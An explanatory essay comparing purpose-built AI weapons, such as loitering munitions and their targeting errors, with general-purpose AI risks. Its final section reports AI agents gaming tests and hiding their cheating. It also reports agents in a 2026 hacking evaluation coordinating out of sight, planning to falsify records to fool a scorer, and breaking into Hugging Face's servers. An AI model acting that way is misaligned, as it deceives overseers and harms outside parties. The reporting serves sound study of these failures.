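# Purpose-built AI weapons and general-purpose AI: how their risks differ

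## What purpose-built destructive systems and general-purpose AI are

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. The Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2 are examples. In designs that can recognise vehicles, a camera sends images to a small onboard computer. Software that has no other use scores how closely each shape in the images resembles a tank or a truck, and the drone steers into a shape that scores highly enough.

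An AI agent is a general-purpose model that uses tools to plan and carry out tasks over many steps. Given a complaint about a slow website, an agent with a web browser and permission to run code may read the server's logs, look up the error message, write a correction and test it. The same agent could draft a contract or, although it was not designed for destruction, help someone break into a stranger's server.

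The munition is an example of a purpose-built destructive system ("purpose-built system" for short), which is a system of limited intelligence that someone designed to kill, damage or disable. Malware that spreads by itself is another example. The agent is an example of general-purpose AI, a model or system that can do a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained it for. That definition follows physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives a very similar one.

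Purpose-built destructive systems are defined by what their makers intended and general-purpose AI by what it can do, so the categories are not opposites. A chess program belongs to neither, and a weapon with a general-purpose model on board would belong partly to both. Aguirre reserves the term "AI" for systems that learn from data or experience, so the purpose-built category also includes systems that are not strictly AI, such as landmines. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This definition is close to the wording that government experts have negotiated at the United Nations.

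The boundary of "general-purpose" is also debatable, though software that only distinguishes trucks from tanks clearly falls outside it. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as narrow AI, while Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks in biology.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

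Aguirre describes AI systems along three axes. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving it. Generality is the range of tasks it can take on and its capacity to adapt to new ones. Intelligence is its competence at cognitive tasks. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at or above the level of top human experts on all three axes, and he wants governments to prevent anyone from building it. The axes are useful even to readers who don't accept that proposal. Aguirre notes that present systems may be strong on one axis and weak on another, for instance autonomous but limited in scope.

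His examples are mostly game-playing programs and language models, but weapons fit the scheme too. The ship's gun in the table is a weapon such as the American Phalanx, in service since the 1970s. It detects incoming missiles by radar and fires on them by itself, because a crew has no time to approve each shot.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Complete once armed | None: one trigger, one effect | None |
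| Ship's automatic gun | High while switched on, within criteria that the crew sets | Very low: a few kinds of incoming threat | Low, though faster than any gunner |
| Loitering munition | Varies by design, from operator approval of each strike to none | Very low: a few classes of target | Moderate, at one visual task |
| Self-spreading malware | High: copies itself without further commands | Low: the kinds of computer its author wrote it for | Low in the best-known cases |
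| Chatbot | Low: replies, then waits | High | High but uneven |
| AI agent | Moderate to high, depending on the permissions a user grants | High | High but uneven |

In a weapon, "autonomous" means only that nobody has to approve the strike, and this can take very simple technology. A pressure plate is enough to let a landmine explode without anyone deciding to set it off, even years after it was armed. Developers of AI agents use the same word for the ability to finish a long task without help, which is harder to achieve because it depends on competence. A landmine has only one step to carry out, but an agent may have many, and Aguirre points out that their reliabilities multiply. If each step of a 20-step task goes right 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

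Even a system that pursues goals need not be general-purpose. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a self-driving car, which has a main goal (travel from A to B), subgoals that it revises along the way, and a model of the road that includes the consequences of its own actions, but can only drive. They warn that weapons that find their own targets could combine limited intelligence and limited agency in the same way.

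Narrow systems can also be powerful. They outplay every human at Go, chess and poker, and they win drone races. The racing is worrying because attack drones also have to fly fast through obstacles. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any well-defined task a person can do, engineers could probably devise a way to score performance and train a narrow system to beat the person. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a system may be extremely dangerous if the one domain in which it excels is harmful to people, however little else it can do. Even programs with almost no intelligence can do harm, as WannaCry and Petya did when they spread across the world in 2017 and locked their victims' files.

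Narrowness limits the kinds of surprise a system can produce. Aguirre separates scope (the domains in which a system operates), behaviour (the sorts of things it does) and results (its actual outputs). A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess, so only its results are unpredictable. General-purpose AI can surprise its developers in all three. By this reasoning, a loitering munition may strike a bus instead of a tank, but it will not act outside the domain it was built for. This makes harm easier to foresee, though it offers little reassurance when the system's only function is to explode.

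### Training, weights and classifiers

The recognition software in a munition is typically a classifier, a program that assigns labels to inputs. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the early layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects.

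A training procedure sets the network's weights, rather than a person. Suppose a developer feeds the network a photograph of a truck, and it outputs a probability of 0.5 for "truck", 0.3 for "bus" and 0.2 for "tank". The training procedure computes a score from the probability on the correct label, works out which small changes to the weights would raise the score, and makes them, so that the same photograph might next yield 0.51 for "truck". Developers repeat this a huge number of times with many photographs. According to Aguirre, essentially all modern neural networks are trained with the same basic procedure, using more complicated scores.

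With this method, a weapon's engineers never write down what a truck looks like, so they have no list of rules to inspect for errors. A classifier like the one above also divides all its probability among the labels it has, so given a picture of a tractor, it will still assign probabilities to truck, bus and tank.

Developers train a general-purpose model on a broader task, which is to predict the next fragment of text, and often of images or sound, across an enormous collection of material. They then refine it with feedback on its answers. The material comes from many kinds of work, from legal argument to computer code, and the model has to learn something about each kind to predict it well. As a result, it develops abilities that its developers neither planned nor foresaw. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The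 finished model is again a set of weights stored in a file.

The two kinds of system also get their goals differently. Engineers decide in advance which classes of object a munition will target, and an operator chooses the time and area. A general-purpose model gets a new goal with each user's request. Aguirre adds that AI systems can form goals that nobody gave them, and says examples are easy to produce.

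### Accident, misuse and loss of control

Either kind of system can cause harm by accident, through misuse or through loss of control. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in the system or a mistake by the people who run it. For example, a munition might attack a school bus because its classifier labeled the bus as a truck, or an AI agent might delete a customer database while clearing disk space.

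Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. With general-purpose AI, for example, a criminal might write malicious code using a model meant for programmers. Misuse is harder to define for a weapon, because destruction is its intended use. It has to mean use by someone the makers never meant to have the weapon, or use against people whom the laws of war protect.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. By this definition, a munition that has lost its radio link and flies on to its target after a ceasefire is out of control, even though its software is working as designed. An agent that works around an order to stop so that it can finish its task is a more troubling case. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a worse case, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining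 it. In February 2026 they judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgement does not cover models released since.

They also group loss of control with ordinary unreliability, as malfunctions. There is a practical reason to separate the two. Turchin and Denkenberger classify catastrophes partly by whose agency is involved, because this indicates whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole, or the AI itself. Better testing, for example, may prevent a munition from hitting a bus by mistake, but it will not stop a buyer who wants to hit buses.

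Some harm falls outside all three routes. A weapon that works perfectly and is used lawfully still kills people. Turchin and Denkenberger also describe dangers for which no single party is to blame, such as an arms race, in which each side builds weapons because the other does.

### How the comparison arose

The comparison grew out of a disagreement about priorities. In August 2017, Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons. That November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that millions of people watched. In the film, palm-sized drones recognise individual people, fly at their heads and explode. In one scene, unknown attackers use the drones to attack students.

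Alexey Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, reports that some people concerned with AI safety objected to the campaign against autonomous weapons. They thought these weapons could not threaten humanity's survival and that attention to them distracted from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Turchin cites Kyle Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a response to the call for a ban. Bogosian, a former artilleryman, mainly argued that nobody had shown such weapons would make war deadlier. He also argued that a hostile superintelligence could manipulate people, hack, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so banning autonomous weapons would hardly slow it down.

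That may be right about a superintelligence, but it doesn't address a weaker system, or a human hacker, that could seize an existing arsenal but not build one. For those cases, Bogosian instead argued that armed forces protect their equipment well and that a hijacked drone need not be worse than a hijacked fighter jet or power plant. This is a claim about engineering that could prove true or false.

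Turchin responded by turning the objections into conditions. One condition was that AGI arrives late relative to progress in narrow AI and manufacturing, which leaves time for cheap drones to accumulate. If this is right, the size of the drone risk depends on when AGI arrives, and nobody can rank the two risks without forecasting both.

Turchin and David Denkenberger then divided AI into narrow AI, "young" AI (above most humans and beginning to improve itself) and "mature" AI (in control of the Earth or more). They claim that different catastrophes dominate at each level. Their examples for narrow AI include swarms of killer drones sent by terrorists and a mistaken command to a robot army. A young AI might kill people in order to take power. For mature AI, they include the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because someone gave it that goal. They conclude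 that no single strategy will prevent all of these catastrophes, and that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work for narrow AI, which depends mainly on the humans around it.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme lists scenarios and leaves their relative probabilities to later work. It also arranges AI along a single line of growing power. They wrote before today's chatbots and agents, and an agent that can program and discuss chemistry but does not improve itself without human help has no obvious place on that line. It fits more easily on Aguirre's axes. The central claim holds under either scheme: what a system can do and who is directing it affect which disasters are worth preparing for.

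In an essay he called very speculative, the AI researcher Richard Ngo considered what risks AI might pose other than those from autonomous agents with general abilities. He worried that a small elite with powerful AI might hold power indefinitely, that narrow systems might become expert at manipulating people, and that new weapons might upset the balance between attack and defence and make war between great powers more likely. He also considered the possible suffering of AI systems themselves. On this view, a weapon that could never kill a large share of humanity might still matter a great deal if it made a major war or a lasting dictatorship more likely.

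More recently, the complaint about attention has reversed. *Position*, a paper by Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues on weapons that use machine learning, argues that superintelligence has crowded autonomous weapons out of the discussion, although the danger from the weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology. They worry that replacing soldiers with machines puts fewer lives at risk and so makes it politically easier to start a war. The point about assumptions is a good one against arguments that rest on superintelligence. It is a weaker objection to concerns about general-purpose AI as a whole, since Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use it in their operations.

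Comparing the risks requires asking the same questions about both categories, because the worst thing one kind of system might do does not settle which is more dangerous. What makes a system go wrong, and does the fault affect one copy or every copy at once? Who can stop it once it is running, and how quickly? What does a newcomer need to obtain one, such as a factory, a supply of parts or a download? Can defenders adapt as fast as attackers? How many people could die in a bad case, and how reliable is that estimate? Two more questions arise because the categories overlap. What changes when a general-purpose model writes the malware or picks the drone's target? Can rules that states draft for weapons apply to a model that nobody built as one?

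## How an autonomous weapon picks a target, and how it errs

Engineers call the software that finds and follows targets automatic target recognition. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides this work into detection, classification and tracking. An attack also requires a sensor to supply the image, a decision to engage, and a flight to the target. Each step works from the previous step's output rather than from the scene itself, so an early mistake carries through to the end.

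### From sensor to impact

When a munition circles over a road looking for military trucks, its software can only use the few camera pixels that fall on each truck. If the camera is 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, then from 1 km away it takes in a strip about 1,150 m across. Each pixel covers 1.8 m, so a 7 m truck is about four pixels long. From 200 m, the same truck is about 19 pixels long. A narrower lens shows more detail but less of the surroundings. CSIS reports that Ukrainian systems now recognise targets from an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 m, and from 2 km in the best conditions. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make both ordinary and infrared cameras less effective. Radar and microphones can help, but they also have limits.

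The image then goes to a detector, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain something of interest. The designers choose a threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. A low threshold lets through bushes, shadows and burnt-out wrecks, while a high one makes the software miss a real truck that is half under a tree. Camouflage lowers a target's score, and clutter adds other objects that score well. Cities are especially difficult because objects stand close together and partly hide one another.

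Next, a classifier labels what is in each box. Some popular programs, such as the open-source YOLOv8, detect and classify in a single pass. Much Ukrainian drone software relies on YOLOv8, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), a trade-press summary of a *Kyiv Independent* investigation. ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module that CSIS describes, recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, but also trucks, minivans and civilian cars. The labels describe what an object looks like, so a truck full of shells gets the same label as a truck full of flour.

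DroneXL quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS as saying that the software can tell a tank from a person, but that nobody has solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The laws of war also protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and on a cheap camera they may look like any other soldier. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly said that the software compares camera images with examples it already has, and does not understand the situation as an operator would.

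Both armies in Ukraine have deployed decoys, such as inflatable tanks and fake artillery, that look like real targets. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition, but it also credits AI with spotting some that deceive the human eye. Both could be true, because a network trained on many images of inflatable tanks may detect a difference that a tired soldier misses, but fail on a new design.

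A new decoy is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. A network trained on summer footage of trucks may later have to recognise trucks covered in snow, painted white or fitted with a welded roof cage to stop drones. Uniforms change, and armies drive vehicles they have captured. The software may give no warning of an error, because a classifier can assign high confidence to its label for an object unlike any in its training data. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining often. CSIS says they prefer small models with small datasets, which they can update quickly and run on cheap chips. However, a small dataset covers fewer of the conditions in which a weapon may be used. The enemy also causes some of the shift deliberately, by studying which features the software recognises and changing them.

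Researchers have also designed patterns to fool a particular network. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a shell pattern that made a Google image classifier label it a rifle from most angles. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé printed a patch that often hid the person holding it from an early version of YOLO. The turtle is more worrying for civilians because it shows that a network can confidently label a harmless object a weapon. Both teams had full access to the network they attacked. An army normally lacks that access, but captured drones may provide it. Ukrainian investigators could read the list of target classes in some Russian drones because it was unencrypted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.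 Defenders in the city of Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones, but it is unclear how well this works.

Tracking links the boxes from one image to the next and outputs the object's position, speed and predicted path. A truck at 60 km/h covers 50 m in three seconds. If trees hide it for that long and two trucks come out on the other side, the tracker may follow the wrong one and give it the label assigned to the first truck in the earlier step. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels and can drift onto a shadow, while better ones keep recognising the object in each new image.

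An autonomous weapon's software uses the track, its label and its score to decide whether to engage, within any limits of time and area that the crew set before launch. The test may be as simple as whether the label is "truck" and the score is above 0.8. Neural networks are often overconfident, so objects labelled "truck" with a score of 0.8 may be trucks much less than 80% of the time. A pilot who saw an ambulance pull up beside the truck might wait, but the munition will do so only if its designers planned for ambulances and gave it a way to recognise them.

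Finally, the software turns the track into steering commands. Wind, power lines and buildings can disrupt the approach. ZIR's makers claim a precision of about 90 cm, but the operators CSIS interviewed expected only to land within a "reasonable" radius, close enough to hit a tank but not to choose which part. The warhead may also fail. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that in about 10% of sorties the drone reached its target but did not explode.

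### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags when targets are rare. Suppose it finds 95% of real targets, wrongly flags only 1% of everything else, and searches countryside with 10,000 objects, 50 of which are targets. On average it flags 47.5 of the targets and 99.5 of the 9,950 other objects, so only about a third of its 147 flags are correct. A munition that attacks the first thing it flags would therefore hit something other than a target about two times out of three.

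The detector's accuracy is the same everywhere, but how often it is right when it flags a target depends on the base rate, the share of objects that are real targets.

| Scene | Objects | Real targets | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty desert | 200 | 50 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 97% |
| Countryside | 10,000 | 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| City | 100,000 | 50 | 47.5 | 999.5 | 4.5% |
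| Countryside after the enemy has left | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

A quick way to do this calculation is to divide the detection rate by the false-alarm rate, which gives 95 here, and multiply the result by the ratio of targets to other objects. In the countryside that ratio is 50 to 9,950, so there are about 0.48 correct flags for each false one (95 × 50/9,950). With this detector, correct flags outnumber false ones only where there is more than one target for every 95 other objects.

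The table's figure for the city is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector works as well there as in the desert. If clutter raised the false-alarm rate to 3%, only 1.6% of flags in the city would be correct. The detector could make no more than one false alarm per 19,000 harmless objects if nine in ten flags there were to be correct. Designers can lower the false-alarm rate by raising the detection threshold, but then the weapon misses more real targets.

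Having a person check each flag helps a great deal. Suppose the checker approves 95% of the real targets and rejects 90% of the false alarms. In the countryside, that leaves about 45 real targets and 10 mistakes, so 82% of attacks would be correct. This assumes the person's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If both look at the same blurred image, objects that fool the software are likely to fool the person too.

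Results from a test range can mislead for the same reason. A range usually has a few old tanks and little else, so it resembles the desert row. A weapon could pass its trials there and then raise mostly false alarms over a town.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that launches missiles from the ground. It recognises targets from radar tracks rather than pictures, using features such as speed and flight path. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

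On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. According to the Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired.

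The automation misclassified the jet using criteria that people had set. These covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and matched to the threat from Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had been taught little about how to recognise a false alarm. The battery was also still waiting for communications equipment that would have let it check with others. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

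On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The crew did even less this time. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic-fire mode. An officer ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready, apparently as a precaution, not to shoot. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired.

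In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that was suited to heavy missile attacks. But in the war, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriots mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, though many of those sorties never came near a Patriot. Those two aircraft made up 18% of the eleven targets that Patriots engaged. Because friendly flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles, a low error rate per flight still meant that a large share of engagements were mistakes, roughly as with the detector in the table.

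The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot. They had a minute to decide and only one source of information, which they had been trained to trust. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 only supervised a system that could fire by itself, and nobody stopped it in time. The accidents are good evidence that human approval and human supervision can both fail, but weaker evidence about cameras and neural networks, which make different mistakes.

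### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported to the Security Council on fighting from the year before. It said forces of the UN-recognised government had used drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 to hunt down the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News reports soon described this as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone.

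The panel's short passage described what the weapons could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in a particular strike, or that such a strike had killed anyone. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM had a reason to say so, although its own advertising had promoted the drone's machine learning. The report supports the narrower claim that someone used a weapon that may have had an autonomous mode. A Kargu-2 can leave the same wreckage whether an operator steers it or it steers itself, so physical evidence alone may never settle the question.

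### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Data from Ukraine is much better, though most of it concerns a limited kind of autonomy. Radio jammers around a vehicle can cut an FPV drone's link to its pilot in the last few hundred metres, so terminal guidance software takes over for that stretch. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose module flies the final 500 m. The pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. The pilot classifies the target and decides to attack, while the software only tracks and steers.

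Three sources give hit rates, and each counted in a different way.

| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Estimates in a study based on interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | One brigade, preliminary data on The Fourth Law's module |
| Jajcay | 43%, or 20–30% including missions that the team had to decline | No figure | His own team |

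The low starting figures make the improvement look large. The same CSIS study reports that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%, and Jajcay's 43% falls within the skilled pilots' range. If a brigade gave the new modules to its best pilots, their skill would account for part of the gain. Jajcay's figure may also overstate the drones' effectiveness, since most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon.

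His breakdown of failures allows a rough check on the claims of 70–80% success. Enemy jamming caused 31% of his team's sorties to fail. If terminal guidance had made all of those sorties hit their targets, the success rate would have risen from 43% to 74%. To reach 80%, the software would also have to prevent other losses, such as those caused by interference from friendly drones or pilots flying into trees. So 70–80% is possible for a team like his, but it is close to the best that guidance could do and an unlikely average for a whole army.

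Opinions at the front differ too. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, argues that the spread of AI guidance since 2025 has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the AI targeting that his unit had tried was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. The makers of VGI-9, another system, claim it can hit targets moving at 80 km/h. The Australian Army Research Centre has warned that contradictory accounts like these persist because each rests on real but partial experience. The evidence supports a substantial improvement against jamming, but not a precise figure for it.

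A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was the right one. If a pilot locks onto a bus by mistake and the drone strikes it, the strike still counts as a hit because the guidance worked.

That omission matters more when the software selects the target, as it does in the Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses well behind Russian lines. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). People still choose the area and the kind of target, but the AI chooses the individual target. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.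 If 1% of them struck the wrong object, more than 100 strikes would have been mistaken. Nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether the true share is higher or lower.

Accounts of autonomy in Ukraine's drone war have changed quickly. In March 2025, CSIS reported finding no full autonomy on the battlefield. That October, DroneXL reported that Ukraine would not let its deep-strike drones choose targets because they spend so long over Russian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has since said that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

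The best-documented civilian deaths came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators also found small computers on board, with terrain images for navigation and code for recognising targets. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to pick out an object there, such as a propane tank.

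This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Libya, because a drone without an antenna cannot take orders in flight. But it comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed was from other drones. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. If that is right, the classifier may have worked perfectly, and the failure came in the last step. A better-trained network would not have prevented that failure or changed people's decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

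### Whether such weapons could err less than soldiers

Soldiers also kill the wrong people, so a weapon that makes mistakes might still be an improvement. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for this in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. He also argued that it would not act out of fear or anger, or ignore information that contradicts earlier assumptions. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. He claimed only that machines might one day do better than people.

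The argument is strongest when an autonomous weapon is compared with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, and weaker when it is compared with a drone pilot several kilometres away, who is also in less danger and can also wait. The pilot already has much of the advantage that Arkin expects from robots, and understands the scene as a human does. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous drone and the same drone with a pilot. The autonomous drone's clearest advantage is that it keeps working when jamming cuts the link, which makes it more likely to reach a target but no more likely to choose the right one. It is also less affected by fatigue. But it cannot yet reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the argument depends on that ability.

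Speed helps less than it seems to. The crew that shot down the Tornado might have avoided their mistake by waiting. Holding fire can also reduce a machine's mistakes, but only if its owners allow it to wait. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that a side whose systems decide in microseconds will beat one that waits minutes for a person, which may be true in a fight between drones.

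An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show the same footage to drone pilots and the software, under the same time pressure, and have a separate panel with better information identify each object. The footage would need realistic numbers of civilians, because of the base-rate problem, and vehicles, weather and decoys absent from the software's training. The researchers would count both wrongful attacks and the times the pilots or the software correctly held fire, which battlefield records rarely show.

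The experiment would have to be large. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a detector makes fewer than one false alarm per 19,000 harmless objects, the standard for the city above, researchers would need to test it on about 57,000 harmless objects without a false alarm. They would have to repeat much of this testing after each retraining, and Ukrainian developers retrain their systems constantly.

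Field data would still be necessary, because no test reproduces an enemy who adapts. Armed forces could store the images and scores that led to each attack, transmit them before impact where a data link exists, and let outsiders compare them with what investigators find on the ground. They would have to count total harm as well as the error rate. If autonomous drones made half as many mistakes per attack but their owners launched three times as many attacks, the total number of mistakes would rise by half.

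## How general-purpose AI goes wrong, and which failures a weapon can share

Like a weapon's classifier, general-purpose AI can misread its input, such as an error message in a log file. AI developers disclosed incidents of a different kind in the summer of 2026, in which agents skilled enough to break into real companies did so while trying to pass tests.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal measure of success while defeating its purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program hit the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race.

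This behaviour can arise in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding model has probability *p* of tampering with the tests that score it, and otherwise works on the problem honestly. Tampering passes at rate *s* and honest work at rate *h*, so the average score is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*h*. In the simplest training procedure, the average update pushes the model towards tampering in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *h*).

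If honest work passes 60% of the time and tampering 30%, the last term is negative and tampering dies out. If the task is impossible, *h* is zero, and any tampering that sometimes succeeds becomes more common. A monitor reduces the reward only for tampering it detects. If the task is impossible and the monitor catches half of the successful tampering and scores it zero, the other half still scores higher than honest work.

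OpenAI found such behaviour in its own training. One agent was supposed to recreate a software package, but it obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests. It counts as cheating any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the differences between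 OpenAI's three could easily be chance, so there is no clear sign that newer models cheat more or less.

Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they often did not admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that they often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. Cheating rates may be lower in office work, because these were hacking tests, and much of the skill they measure is getting around restrictions.

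### Learning the wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Several goals can earn the same score in training, in which case the score doesn't show which one the model has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to reach a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far right.

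OpenAI suspects that something similar taught its agents to communicate without permission. It trains some models to work in teams, and in rare cases agents without any team tools found other ways to contact one another. Severe cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over the same training run. In team training, a model would have earned the same scores whether it learned to cooperate only with assigned teammates or with any agent it could reach. OpenAI has no experimental result to confirm this explanation, but it could test it by training a similar model without teamwork and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

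### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

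OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of AI agents with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent has to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

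On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board on an internal OpenAI service. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, including by falsifying the records of their own actions.

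About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

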